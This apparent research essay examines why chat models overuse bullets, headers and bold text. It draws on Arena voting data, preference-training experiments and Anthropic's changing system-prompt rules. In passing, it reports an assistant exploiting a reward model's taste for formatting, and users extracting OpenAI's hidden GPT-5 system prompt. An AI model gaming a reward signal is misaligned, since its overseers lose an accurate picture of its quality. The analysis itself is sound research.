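A regression coefficient does not necessarily measure what raters like, as Showdown's result on response time shows. Its users favoured slower answers, though few people enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that users may have associated the delay with more careful thought, or that something else the regression left out explains the pattern. By contrast, Caoui found that Arena's voters liked reasoning models less than other models with similar benchmark scores, and attributed this to the reasoning models' slowness.

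Other problems could make the effect of formatting look too small. Headings and Markdown symbols use tokens, so controlling for length removes a little of formatting's effect. More importantly, Arena voters compare whole answers, so larger differences in content can hide a preference about layout.

Suppose every voter gives a formatted answer one extra point, while the content of two answers differs by a random amount with a standard deviation of 25 points. The formatted answer then wins 51.6% of the time, as the Arena coefficients suggest. If the content were identical, the formatted answer would win every time. This may explain why people mostly chose the lists in Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs, even though Arena's list coefficient is close to zero.

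A randomised trial could settle much of this. Researchers would produce plain and formatted versions of one answer with the same wording, then show each voter one of them at random against the same rival answer. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials on length and Markdown. If the plain version won 50% of the time and the formatted one 51.6%, the trial would need about 30,000 votes, split evenly between the versions, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is few for Arena, whose users had cast over four million votes by October 2025, but far more than most academic studies collect. Showing the two versions directly against each other could take far fewer votes, because they would differ only in layout.

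### When is a taste for formatting a mistake?

Even a perfect trial of this kind would show only what people choose. Caoui's study treats choices as a measure of benefit, as is common in economics. On that assumption, if users pick the formatted answer, it is worth more to them, and a company that supplies it has improved its product. Caoui uses this method to estimate that the benefit per user rose by 38–54% between July 2024 and July 2025. Greater model intelligence accounts for 61% of the gain for the average user. For practical guidance, such as advice and instructions, features such as tone, readability and formatting account for about 44–47% of the gain.

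Contrary to this view, a preference for bullet points can be mistaken, because people usually want an answer for some further purpose, such as cooking a dish, choosing a phone plan or understanding a diagnosis. They vote before they have done any of these things, so a voter who takes neat headings as a sign of accuracy can choose the worse answer and never find out.

Voting may itself favour lists, because an Arena voter has to compare two answers, and two lists are easier to compare than two essays. Someone reading a single answer in an app doesn't have to make that comparison. Arena's conversations are also short, averaging 1.3 exchanges in Caoui's data, so most votes reflect a first impression.

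LMArena has some evidence that preferences change later in a session. When users continued after their first vote, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in the later rounds and all the Gemini models did worse. LMArena found that this was partly because the Gemini models did better when the previous answer also came from a Gemini model. Voters may also have grown tired of long answers, since Caoui found that Anthropic's models consistently wrote shorter ones than Google's, but LMArena had already adjusted these scores for style.

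To find out whether the preference is a mistake, researchers would have to measure how well readers can use an answer. They could give two groups the same facts about three phone plans, in prose for one group and as a list for the other, then ask which plan is cheapest for someone who uses 20 gigabytes a month. Speed and accuracy would show whether the list helped readers find information. A question such as why the cheapest plan becomes the most expensive after a year would test whether they understood how the facts fit together. A list could help with the first task and hurt on the second, because splitting facts into bullets often removes connecting words such as "because" and "unless".

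Arena and Showdown recorded readers' preferences but not their performance, so their data can't show whether a preference for the list is a good guide for training. It would be if readers also did better with the list. If they did equally well with both formats, the preference would be a harmless taste that a company could satisfy or ignore. A reward model trained on their votes would be learning an error only if they preferred the list but did worse with it.

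The differences between tasks suggest that at least part of the preference is sensible. In Caoui's estimates, bold text, tables and lists add the most value when people want information or practical guidance, and so often scan for one fact or follow steps in order. If people simply liked decoration, there would be no obvious reason for the preference to be strongest in these tasks. The Skywork reward model described earlier similarly gave lists a large bonus in how-to guides but almost none on a broad mix of prompts.

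People also differ from one another, though the most striking evidence for this is weak. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used 2023 votes from 115 active Arena users to rank chatbots separately for each user, then compared these rankings with the overall one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average correlation was only 0.04, which they take to mean that most users' preferences have little to do with the average.

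But these users had submitted an average of 59 different prompts each to rank 20 models, so each user saw each model only about six times. With so few votes, personal rankings would look erratic even if everyone had the same taste. The same votes gave an average correlation of 0.43 under the Elo method, and such a wide gap between the two scoring methods suggests that much of the disagreement is noise. The study also didn't test formatting directly.

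Caoui's larger analysis gives better evidence of real differences between users. Their tastes vary significantly, mainly over style, including length, tone and formatting. Caoui also cautions that Arena attracts researchers, engineers and early adopters, who may notice formatting more than most people do. If so, the average person's preference for formatting could be even weaker than Arena's votes suggest.

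A weak average preference can also hide stronger preferences that cancel out. If 58% of voters chose the formatted answer 60% of the time, and the other 42% chose it 40% of the time, formatted answers would win 51.6% of all votes. Training a model on those votes would teach it to format more for everyone, including the 42% who prefer prose.

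## How do the models format when the product's prompt is absent?

Most chatbots still use lists, headers and bold text unasked when the company's app prompt is absent. The amount varies widely between models, and OpenAI has made several of its models avoid Markdown in the API. In a comparison from early 2025, Claude used less bold and fewer headers than its main rivals, though it still wrote lists. No one appears to have published the most useful test, which would ask one Claude model the same questions with and without Anthropic's formatting rules.

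Running the models without the product's prompt is the most direct test of formatting bias. If Anthropic's rules suppress a habit of overusing bullets, the bullets should return when the rules are removed. Evidence about judges is less direct, since a company whose raters love lists can still end up with a model that writes plain paragraphs.

### Formatting on Arena

Arena's users don't reach the models through the Claude or ChatGPT app, so those apps' prompts shouldn't affect the answers they see. Caoui counted the formatting in answers from June to August 2024 and from April to July 2025. The last two columns convert the counts to rates, assuming 0.75 words per token.

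| Element | Per answer, 2024 | Per answer, 2025 | Per 100 words, 2024 | Per 100 words, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headers | 0.72 | 3.39 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Bold passages | 6.23 | 17.95 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Numbered items | 3.52 | 4.62 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Bullets | 5.00 | 14.50 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| All four | 15.47 | 40.46 | 3.7 | 5.4 |

Relative to length, headers more than doubled, while numbered items fell by about a quarter. The share of answers with a table rose from 2% to 10%, and the share with an emoji from 2% to 15%.

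The amount of formatting varies widely between answers. In 2025 the mean number of bold passages was 18 and the standard deviation was 32, so a minority of very heavily formatted answers pulls the average up.

Besides the models' habits, the mix of requests and the set of models also changed between the two periods. Requests for practical guidance, which often suit a list, rose from 10% to 19% of English-language battles, while mathematics fell from 11% to 4%. Caoui's data cover 55 models in the first period and 52 in the second, but only four appear in both.

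Caoui compared individual models using a regression that adjusts for topic and calendar quarter. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of answers with tables was 24 percentage points higher than that of a reference group of other companies' models, so its raw share could be slightly higher than 24%. It used tables much less often than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but much more often than Anthropic's models.

The use of headers and bold also varied between models. Arena has released the conversations, so anyone can count each formatting element for each model. The conversations include answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, whose app prompts contained some of Anthropic's strictest rules on lists.

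### Telling models apart by layout

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested whether formatting alone can identify the model that wrote an answer. They collected 11,000 answers from each of five commercial models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They then replaced the text with the marker "xxx", leaving only the bold, italics, headers, numbering, bullets and code blocks, and trained a classifier to guess which model wrote each answer.

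The classifier was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. With four smaller open chat models, it was right 77.7% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Each model therefore has a fairly stable layout of its own, even though they all answered the same questions.

Claude was partly recognisable because many of its answers had no bold text or headers, which the other four models used more often. In the researchers' examples, ChatGPT puts a header over the answer and bolds the key point of each numbered item, while Claude writes simple numbered or bulleted lists.

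This fits Anthropic's rules from the same period rather well. The November 2024 ban for Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered lists, which the model did use, but not headers or bold, which it often omitted. A company might write that kind of rule to correct a habit or simply because it disliked bullets. Claude formatted more sparingly than other models, but we can't tell from that whether Anthropic thought it still used too many bullets.

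Anthropic also expected some developers to find Claude's default formatting too heavy. Its *Prompting best practices* includes a sample instruction against "excessive" Markdown and bullet points, for products without the app's prompt. The instruction allows simple headings, discourages bold and italics, and limits lists to separate items that suit a list or to cases where the user asks for one. As with similar rules, Anthropic advises developers to remove or replace it for Fable 5.1.

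Sun and colleagues also tested four base models, which had only been pretrained. The classifier's accuracy was only 38.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, probably because base models mostly write plain text. The difference from the chat models suggests that distinctive layouts come largely from later training. But the base models were continuing passages from web pages, while the chat models were answering questions, so some of the difference could come from the task.

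### OpenAI's plain-text defaults

According to OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, the company's reasoning models have avoided Markdown in the API by default since the 17 December 2024 version of o1. Developers who want Markdown can put "Formatting re-enabled" on the first line of their instructions.

The switch may not have worked for every model. In *o3 / o4-mini Restore Markdown Formatting*, a forum post from the day OpenAI released the two models, a developer reported that both models returned unformatted text even with the phrase. Scale AI also received many unformatted answers from them. Arena may have sent an instruction that turned formatting on, or OpenAI may have changed the models' behaviour after release, so Arena's figures for o3 and o4-mini don't reliably show how these models format without instructions.

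In the API, GPT-5 also writes without Markdown by default. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* gives a short instruction that usually gets the model to use lists, tables and code formatting. The effect can fade in a long conversation, in which case OpenAI suggests repeating the instruction every three to five user messages.

It is unclear whether OpenAI trained GPT-5 to write this way or instructs it to in a hidden prompt each time. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked the model for the date through the API and got the correct answer. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the date in French, so something other than his prompt was supplying the date.

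Willison quotes part of a hidden message that another user, Tommy Hughes, had extracted. A longer version in *TO OPENAI*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, tells the model to avoid Markdown, LaTeX and tables unless someone explicitly asks for them, but adds "Bullet lists are acceptable." OpenAI hasn't confirmed either text. Both contain a distinctive passage about output that code may need to parse, which makes them more believable, although they have the same date and one could have influenced the other.

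If the longer text is genuine, GPT-5's plain style comes at least partly from a prompt. In that case, a researcher who sends GPT-5 no system prompt would still be testing a model with formatting instructions. The o1 phrase looks more like something OpenAI taught the model to recognise, but a hidden message could also explain it.

By either method, a company can set whichever default suits its customers, regardless of what its raters prefer. The API default can also differ from the app's, since ChatGPT can display Markdown and a developer's program might not. OpenAI may since have dropped the plain-text default. Its guide current in December 2026, *Using GPT-6.2*, doesn't give a default for Markdown.

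### Before and after preference training

Removing the prompt can show that a model has a formatting habit, but not what caused it. Researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the same model saved after each training stage, to separate the effect of training on example answers from that of preference training. Outside researchers don't have these checkpoints for Claude or GPT.

Checkpoints from successive stages of training are available for Tülu and Olmo, two families of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists downloadable checkpoints at three sizes, from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Each size has a model trained on example answers, a version further trained with DPO, and a final version further trained with reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Researchers already use such checkpoints for related questions. *Where does output diversity collapse in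 post-training?* (2026) compares 13 versions of Olmo 3 to find where answers become more alike, and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses Tülu and Olmo checkpoints to study varieties of language.

No one appears to have published a count of headers, bullets and bold across these checkpoints. Lambert's comparison of two Tülu 3 answers, described earlier, covers a single question. Such a count could take little work, since it needs only a few hundred questions and a script that counts symbols.

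Other experiments offer indirect evidence. In *From Lists to Emojis*, preference training made bold text common in a model that had rarely used it after learning from examples alone. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with different reward models. Headers, bold and list items increased substantially with a reward model trained on English preferences, and moderately with a baseline reward model. The researchers attribute the larger increase to the assistant exploiting a preference in the reward model. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was already a finished chat model, so the experiment shows preference training increasing the model's existing use of formatting rather than introducing it.

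*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares the two kinds of training more cleanly. The researchers counted the bold section headings in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers. They trained some copies of the model with DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had more headings than the rejected one, and others on the preferred answers alone, as examples to imitate.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model normally writes six headings. The training pairs prefer three headings to two. Imitating the preferred answers moves the model down towards three. DPO pushes it above six, because the model learns from the comparison that more headings are better, even though no answer in the data has as many as six. In the experiments, reversing the pairs or using pairs with equal numbers of headings eliminated the increase.

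Preference training can produce answers more heavily formatted than anything the labellers saw. A company could remove every heavily formatted answer from its preference data and still train a model that formats too much, if labellers keep preferring the slightly more formatted answer. However, the pairs here were built to differ in the number of headings, and in ordinary data many other differences also affect which answer labellers prefer.

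Preference training may also make answers longer. In *PRISM-X* (2026), models fine-tuned on people's preferences wrote first replies averaging 355 characters, compared with 306 for the untuned model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that preference data often encourages wordy answers and describes adjusting its own data to counter this. Longer answers usually contain more formatting, so a count across the Olmo 3 checkpoints could understate how much ordinary preference training increases it.

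Even a full set of checkpoints wouldn't completely separate the two sources. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the example answers for Olmo 3's Instruct model came partly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which had already gone through preference training. Sun and colleagues found that such examples pass on a style. They trained two copies of one base model, each on answers from a different chat model, and a classifier could then tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. An Olmo checkpoint that already used many bullets before DPO might have learned them from examples written by a model that had picked them up in preference training.

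### The test an outsider can run

Researchers can directly test how Anthropic's published system prompts affect formatting. They can send a few hundred questions to a Claude model through the API, asking each question once with no system prompt and once with the published one. A script then counts headers, list items and bold passages and divides by the number of words. The script should skip code blocks, as the HelpSteer3 researchers did, because a number sign in code can mark a comment instead of a header.

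For example, the bulleted answer about bread from the first section has one header, two bullets and two bold words in 18 words of text, or about 28 elements per 100 words. Very short answers can produce extreme rates like this, so the researcher should pool the words from all the answers before dividing, and report how many answers contain any formatting.

The questions put to the models should cover casual chat, emotional situations, simple facts, explanations, reports and step-by-step tasks, because Anthropic's rules treat these differently. Questions that ask for a list should be grouped separately.

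Suppose one model writes 6 formatting elements per 100 words without the prompt, slightly above the 2025 average on Arena, and 1 with it. A 400-word answer might have 2 headers, 12 bullets and 10 bold phrases without the prompt, but only about 4 elements with it. This model formats heavily by default, and the prompt suppresses most of that formatting.

That result would be evidence that the rule was a correction, especially if the rate was also high for questions about a bereavement or a bad day at work. If nearly all the formatting was in recipes and product comparisons, the model might be using lists sensibly, and the company would be imposing a plainer style than the content needs. The fall from 6 to 1 wouldn't show whether the habit came from biased judges or whether the company had measured the problem before writing its rule.

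If another model writes 1 formatting element per 100 words both with and without the prompt, there is no sign of a current habit for the rule to correct. The company may have written the rule as house style, kept it from an older model, or included it to guard against rare cases. It might also have trained the model to follow the rule and left the text in the prompt. In each case, the rule would be weak evidence of how much the current model formats by default.

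A system prompt can change how a model formats its answers without changing the average. If Fable 5.1's prompt added bullets to comparisons and removed them from personal chats, the two changes could cancel out. The researcher would see this only by reporting the results for each type of question separately.

Detecting a large change doesn't require a huge sample. If the prompt's effect varied between questions with a standard deviation of 8 elements per 100 words, testing 100 questions would give an average effect with a 95% margin of error of about ±1.6. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 6 to 1, but not to show that a rate of 1 had stayed the same, although the effect should vary less for a model that rarely formats.

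A researcher could also swap the prompts between models, giving Fable 5.1 the November 2024 ban on lists and an older model the Fable 5.1 rules. This would show how much of any difference in formatting comes from the model and how much from the prompt's wording.

### What could distort the result

Adding Anthropic's published prompt in the API doesn't recreate the app, which also adds unpublished instructions depending on the features in use. The description of these that Willison got from Fable 5.1 includes blocks on memory, past chats, web search, citations and files, any of which could affect layout. The researcher can ask the app the same questions with as many features as possible turned off, and compare the answers with those from the API under the published prompt. A large difference would suggest that unpublished instructions or different settings affect the formatting.

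The system prompt's own formatting can also affect the formatting of the answer. Anthropic tells developers that removing Markdown from a prompt can reduce the Markdown in the answer. If a prompt asks for plain prose but is full of headers and bullets, its layout may work against its instructions. Comparing the full prompt with no prompt measures only the net effect of the instructions and the layout.

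A third set of answers, written under the same prompt with only its formatting rules deleted, would help isolate the effect of those rules. If the rate was 6 with no prompt, 4 without the formatting rules and 1 with the full prompt, the rules would account for 3 points of the 5-point fall. The other 2 points would come from other parts of the prompt, such as instructions to be brief or warm.

Training is harder to control for. A company could train a model with a system prompt in place and reward it for following the formatting rules. The model might then write plainly when it saw that prompt and format heavily without it, so the test would overstate how well the rule would work on a model that had never seen it. Or the plain style might carry over to every setting, and the test would find little formatting with or without the prompt, even though the rule had once corrected a habit of heavy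 formatting. Rewording the rule is a partial check. If the original works much better than a paraphrase with the same meaning, the model has probably learned to respond to that exact wording.

The model can change between runs with the product's prompt and runs without it. OpenAI warns that different snapshots from the same model family may give different results, and recommends that developers specify an exact version, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23. One name can also cover several versions, as in Arena's data, which include versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June and October 2024. The researcher should use one dated version throughout and alternate between runs with and without the prompt on the same day. Old screenshots from an app are a poor substitute, because the company may have changed both the model and the prompt since then.

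## Do the rules correct a trained habit or set a house style?

Anthropic's rules probably correct a trained habit and also set a house style. The general limits on bullets and bold look like corrections of a real habit, while the rules for refusals and emotional conversations look more like house style. The case for a correction is stronger because Anthropic has since acknowledged that its earlier models had this habit, though it didn't give preference training as the cause.

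### What each explanation predicts

If a company writes a rule to correct a trained habit, we would expect it to know about the habit and to target whatever the model overuses. We would also expect it to offer a similar rule to developers, since they would run into the same habit through the API, and to relax or delete the rule once a new model no longer has the habit.

If the rules set a house style, the company's reasons for them should be about readers and tone. The rules should vary between products, since people read a chat app and a coding tool differently, but they should be the same for every model within a product. They should also remain when a new model formats less by default.

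Justifying a rule by tone is weak evidence that it sets a house style, because a company may also correct a trained habit for how it sounds. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" because these words seem disingenuous. Willison describes the rule as a response to a common complaint about Claude's style. Breunig calls it a hot fix, and guesses that the habit was hard to train out of the model or that someone reported it too late.

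Timing is a better test. When a model starts to format less, a correction should loosen and a house-style rule should not.

### Prompts as records of old faults

Outside observers suspected a formatting habit well before Anthropic confirmed one. Willison compared prompts to warning signs in 2025 and wrote that a prompt can often be read as a list of things the model used to do. Breunig similarly describes such rules as hot fixes for faults that later training may remove.

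Willison's own work shows that this doesn't explain every rule. In September 2026 he linked Fable 5.1's new ban on reproducing song lyrics to news from days earlier that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic. Claude may well have reproduced lyrics before then, but the lawsuit seems to explain the rule's timing better than any change in the model does.

Breunig also sees the formatting rules as more than fixes. He attributes the exception for friendly and emotional chats to Anthropic's growing user base, because one prompt has to suit a huge range of people and tasks. This product design explanation would apply even if Claude had never overused bullets.

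### Anthropic's account of the habit

The best evidence that the rules correct a trained habit comes from Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1. Anthropic says there that earlier models overused bullets and bold in chat, and that many prompts contain rules to reduce this. Fable 5.1 uses less bold and is less likely to use headers, lists or quotation marks, so Anthropic suggests replacing those rules with one about when formatting is appropriate.

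Anthropic can compare its models across far more conversations than outsiders can, so its description deserves considerable weight. But Anthropic doesn't identify the earlier models or explain how it decided they used too many bullets.

The replacement rule Anthropic suggested to developers closely matches its own app's prompt for Fable 5.1. The rule's first sentence, which allows lists on request or when they make complex content clearer, is almost word for word the app's first list rule. The sentences on requests for minimal formatting are also nearly identical, and both texts include an instruction to use plain prose in personal or emotional exchanges. Anthropic was advising developers to make much the same change it had made in its own app, so the app's older rules probably shared at least some of their purpose with the developers' rules.

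The order in which Anthropic added its restrictions also fits a trained habit. The 2024 ban on lists matched the layout that Sun and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, and Anthropic added bold and headers to its rules only in 2025. If later models used more of both, the company had a reason to extend the rules. Counting bold text and headers in successive Claude models' answers on Arena could test this.

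The guide describes a similar cycle with progress updates. Some earlier models gave frequent updates during long tasks, so developers told them to hold their findings for the final response. Fable 5.1 gives fewer updates by default, and users can wait minutes without hearing anything. Anthropic advises developers to delete the old instruction before they add a new one.

Anthropic doesn't seem to consider outdated formatting rules a serious problem, since the same guide says prompts for Fable 5 should work well on Fable 5.1 without changes.

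### The rule Anthropic offers developers

Anthropic's older guide for Claude 4 models, from Opus 4 to Haiku 4.5, already included a sample rule against heavy formatting for developers to use. In it, Anthropic asks for complete paragraphs in reports, technical explanations and other long texts, tells Claude never to write a series of "overly short" bullet points, and warns against "fragmenting information into isolated points".

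The sample closely resembles the app's rules from the same period, but it allows simple headings, while the Sonnet 4.5 app prompt discouraged headings. This difference probably reflects the product, since headings are more useful in a long document than in a chat reply.

The sample alone doesn't prove that Claude's default was a problem. Anthropic presents it as a way to get more control over formatting, and the guide includes samples for many preferences, such as one that makes Claude more willing to act without being asked and another that makes it hold back. For Markdown in ordinary answers, however, the guide only has a sample for using less. If developers had complained as often about too little formatting, we would expect one for using more.

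The sample also includes the claim that replacing excessive formatting with prose "will improve user satisfaction". Anthropic cites no evidence for this, and formatted answers did slightly better in the votes on Arena and Showdown. The claim could still be true, because a small preference for formatting doesn't mean people like too much of it. Anthropic may have included the claim mainly to persuade Claude, since the same guide advises developers to explain the reasons behind their instructions.

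Anthropic's current guide has almost the same sample, followed by a warning that on Fable 5.1 such a rule "can suppress structure the content needs". Anthropic asks readers to treat advice that names a model as measured on that model, which suggests it tested this effect, but it gives no results.

The warning names only Fable 5.1, but the guide also covers Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic therefore still offers the old rule for most of its current models and advises against it for the one whose default it describes as plainer. This strongly supports the corrective explanation. The guide's summary of how Fable 5.2 differs doesn't mention formatting, so it is unclear whether that model kept the plainer default.

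### Why the rules loosened in Fable 5.1

Anthropic relaxed the general formatting restrictions in its app's system prompt for a model that formats less, as one would expect if the rules correct a trained habit. But Anthropic could also have made this edit because the model follows instructions better.

Suppose a list would improve 30% of answers. An older model uses lists in 60% of its answers, and a rule against them halves this to the ideal 30%. If a new model uses lists in only 30% of answers by default, the same rule cuts the share to 15%. The share also falls to 15% if the new model still defaults to lists in 60% of answers but follows the rule more closely and drops three quarters of them. In both cases, Anthropic would see too few lists in its app and have a reason to relax the rule.

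Anthropic's warning supports the first explanation because it concerns how much Fable 5.1 formats by default. Earlier prompts also support it. Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely, yet the word "never" returned to the list rules with Opus 4. Anthropic said Opus 4.5 and 4.6 responded more strongly to system prompts than their predecessors, and advised developers to soften aggressive language about when to use tools. But it kept the ban on lists in reports for both models.

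Instruction following improved again with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises developers that a brief instruction can now replace a list of individual behaviours, and that instructions designed for older models can make the output worse. Anthropic shortened the app's list rules for Fable 5 but kept most of the restrictions. The model still tended to over-format to some degree, at least in coding, where it could write "heavily-structured" descriptions of code changes unless told otherwise. Anthropic loosened the restrictions only with Fable 5.1, when it reported a plainer default.

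Other edits in the Fable 5.1 prompt suggest that instruction following played some part. In the unofficial copy that Breunig examined, the Fable 5 prompt set the number of tool calls, from one for a single fact to as many as ten for deeper research. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced these numbers with an instruction to use as many calls as a good answer needs and no more. Breunig suggests that the older model may have followed the numbers too literally.

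A fading formatting habit can't explain that edit. Anthropic may have been replacing exact rules with judgement in several parts of the prompt, including the one on lists. But Breunig also found a longer, more exact rule about which financial details Claude can store.

Anthropic's general advice on writing prompts could explain some of the new wording. Its *Best practices for prompt engineering* gives "NEVER use bullet points" as an example of a less effective instruction, in a section on explaining the reasons for instructions. This might be why the Fable 5.1 prompt says that formatting sounds too formal in personal chats. The advice doesn't explain why Claude can now use more lists elsewhere, since Anthropic could have kept the ban and added a reason for it.

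Anthropic has also been looking for ways to keep instructions out of the prompt until the model needs them. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* describes moving instructions for verification and code review from Claude Code's main prompt into separate files. Anthropic may have deleted the example of a list written with commas to shorten the prompt, but that would not explain whether a prompt forbids or permits lists, since either rule can be short.

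Claude Opus 5 is the hardest case for the corrective explanation. Anthropic's 9 November 2026 prompt for the model has the same permission for lists as Fable 5.1's. But the current developer guide doesn't describe Opus 5 as a model that formats less. Its summary of how Opus 5 differs from earlier Opus models covers matters such as response length and task scope, but not formatting.

If Opus 5 without a system prompt still formats as heavily as earlier models, Anthropic relaxed the rule even though the habit remained. Anthropic's taste may have changed, perhaps after complaints about dense paragraphs, or it may have trusted the model to judge when a list helps. If Opus 5 formats less by default, its prompt fits the explanation that the rules correct a trained habit. Testing the model through the API without a system prompt would help show which is the case.

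The new permission for lists may also be a correction, for a model that uses too few lists where an older model used too many. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1 includes chat replies with too little structure among the problems developers may notice, and the suggested rule allows lists where they help.

### Did the ban make Fable 5 write worse?

If Breunig is right that the prompt is part of the reason Fable 5 and Opus 5 "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", Anthropic overcorrected and made Claude's prose worse while trying to improve its layout.

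This could happen if a model still plans its answer as a series of separate points. A rule against bullets removes the symbols but doesn't supply the words that connect one point to the next. Asked how to store bread, the model might write something that has no bullets but still reads like a list, such as "Counter: two or three days. Use a paper bag. Freezer: three months. Slice first."

However, the ban on lists in reports and explanations had been in the app since Opus 4, more than a year before Fable 5, and Breunig's complaint is about the 2026 models. Fable 5's writing may have suffered more because the model followed the rule more closely. In that case, the problem came from the combination of an old rule and a new model.

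Fable 5 could also write in a compressed style without the ban. In its guide for developers, whose products don't include the app's prompt, Anthropic warns that the model can produce hard-to-follow text, with arrows in place of sentences and references to reasoning the user never saw. This happens in long conversations, especially after many tool calls, so it may have a different cause from the curt paragraphs Breunig noticed in ordinary use.

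The guide recommends telling Fable 5 to select what to include instead of squeezing everything into fragments. This suggests that another possible cause is pressure to be brief, which can lead a model to shorten its sentences when it should leave out points, whether or not it can use bullets.

Dense writing also continued after the ban ended. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's prose is sometimes denser than Fable 5's, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. This doesn't disprove Breunig's claim, which is about curt sentences, but it shows that removing a rule against lists doesn't guarantee readable paragraphs. In the November prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic allows lists but also tells Claude to prefer short, direct sentences to "compressed or clever phrasing", apparently because it thought allowing lists wouldn't be enough.

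Breunig offers his claim only as a partial explanation, and in that form it is plausible. To test it, researchers could ask Fable 5 the same chat questions with and without the ban, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Readers who didn't know which prompt produced each answer could then judge how well the sentences connect. They would need to see only answers without bullets from both groups, since bullets would reveal which prompt was used.

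### Rules that stayed or became stricter

The rule for personal conversations is the best evidence of a house style. Anthropic made this rule stricter for Fable 5.1 while relaxing its general formatting limits, even though the model used fewer lists and less bold by default and so needed less correction.

Anthropic may have tightened the rule because it feared the new permission for lists would affect personal chats too. Tightening it for that reason would still be a decision about how those chats should sound.

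The rule against bullets in refusals, which Anthropic introduced to make refusals gentler, also remained after the habit ended. The Fable 5.1 prompt separately encourages Claude to keep a conversational tone when it can't or won't help, so the rule fits a broader idea of how refusals should sound.

A rule that stays in the prompt isn't always one the company still wants. Anthropic copied the ungrammatical sentence about lists in reports from one prompt to the next for almost a year, so it can't have reconsidered every line each time. Old rules can also do harm without anyone noticing. Breunig describes how the writer Mike Taylor got terrible results from Fable with existing instructions for making presentations, and much better results after deleting a good part of them. The refusal rule is better evidence of a lasting preference than the ungrammatical sentence, because Anthropic kept it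 while cutting or changing most of the rules around it.

The tone and formatting section of Opus 5's November prompt also complicates the case for a house style, because it lacks the rules for refusals and personal chats. A house style for the app should cover both models, since users can switch between them mid-conversation.

Users can also switch models without choosing to. According to the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic's safeguards redirect some requests from the Fable models to Opus 5, on average in less than 5% of sessions. These requests concern sensitive topics such as cybersecurity, where Claude is more likely to decline. Some refusals to people who chose Fable 5.1 may therefore come from Opus 5, which doesn't have the rule against bullets in refusals.

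Perhaps Opus 5 already writes plainly when it declines a request or talks about someone's feelings, in which case the rules for Fable 5.1 would be partly corrective. Anthropic may also think its other instructions for Opus 5 are enough, because they ask for a warm tone, natural dialogue and attention to when emotions matter more than practicalities.

Comparing the prompts for Anthropic's own products would better test whether the rules set a house style. If the prompt for its coding tool, Claude Code, allowed lists freely while the chat app's prompt restricted them for the same model, the difference would have to come from the product. But Willison notes that Anthropic publishes the prompts for its chat apps and not those for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its tool for office work.

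### What caused the habit?

Anthropic confirms the habit in its statement but doesn't mention preference training, raters or reward models. Claude could instead have learned to overuse bullets from the example answers it was trained on.

The change in Fable 5.1 doesn't show what caused the habit either. Anthropic could have removed a bias from its reward model, written plainer example answers or directly penalised unnecessary formatting. Any of these could reduce formatting, even if the model had learned the habit at a different stage of training.

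Fable 5.1's tendency to use too little formatting may be a sign that Anthropic trained against the habit and went too far. Fein and colleagues saw signs of a similar overcorrection for length in several newer reward models. But the plainer style could also be a side effect of other training, such as an effort to make Claude's writing more natural. Anthropic hasn't said whether the change was intentional.

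### How to classify the rules

| Kind of rule | More likely purpose | Confidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| General limits on bullets and bold, up to Fable 5 | Correction | High | Anthropic doesn't mention its own app when it describes the habit |
| General limits on headers | Correction | Moderate | Anthropic says that earlier models overused bullets and bold, and doesn't mention headers |
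| No lists in reports and explanations | Correction, with some house style | Moderate | Anthropic describes the habit only in chat |
| Lists allowed where they help, from Fable 5.1 | Response to a weaker habit | Moderate | Opus 5 has the same rule without a reported change in its default |
| No formatting in personal chats | House style | Fairly high | Opus 5's rules on tone and formatting don't include it |
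| No bullets in refusals | House style | Moderate | Same doubt; Claude may also have had a habit of bulleted refusals |
| No formatting when the user asks for none | User's choice | Moderate | Claude may have been ignoring such requests |
| Spacing and Markdown standards | Correct display | High | None that concerns the amount of formatting |

The ban on lists in reports is harder to classify than the general limits. Users can ask for reports in chat, so Anthropic's description of the habit may include them, but the company could also believe that reports should be in paragraphs. In its sample for developers, Anthropic asks for long texts that lead the reader through ideas, which suggests that it does believe this. The ban disappeared with Fable 5.1, which suggests that it was there to correct a habit, although Anthropic could also have dropped it because its taste changed.

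The rule on requests for no formatting doesn't track how much a model over-formats. Anthropic dropped it for Fable 5, which still had some tendency to over-format, and restored it for Fable 5.1, which had less. The rule probably exists because the company wants users to decide how responses are formatted. Anthropic's app also lets them save preferences for tone and formatting, and Claude would undermine that setting if it ignored an explicit request.

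Display rules can be corrective too. Anthropic may have asked for blank lines around lists because Claude was leaving them out.
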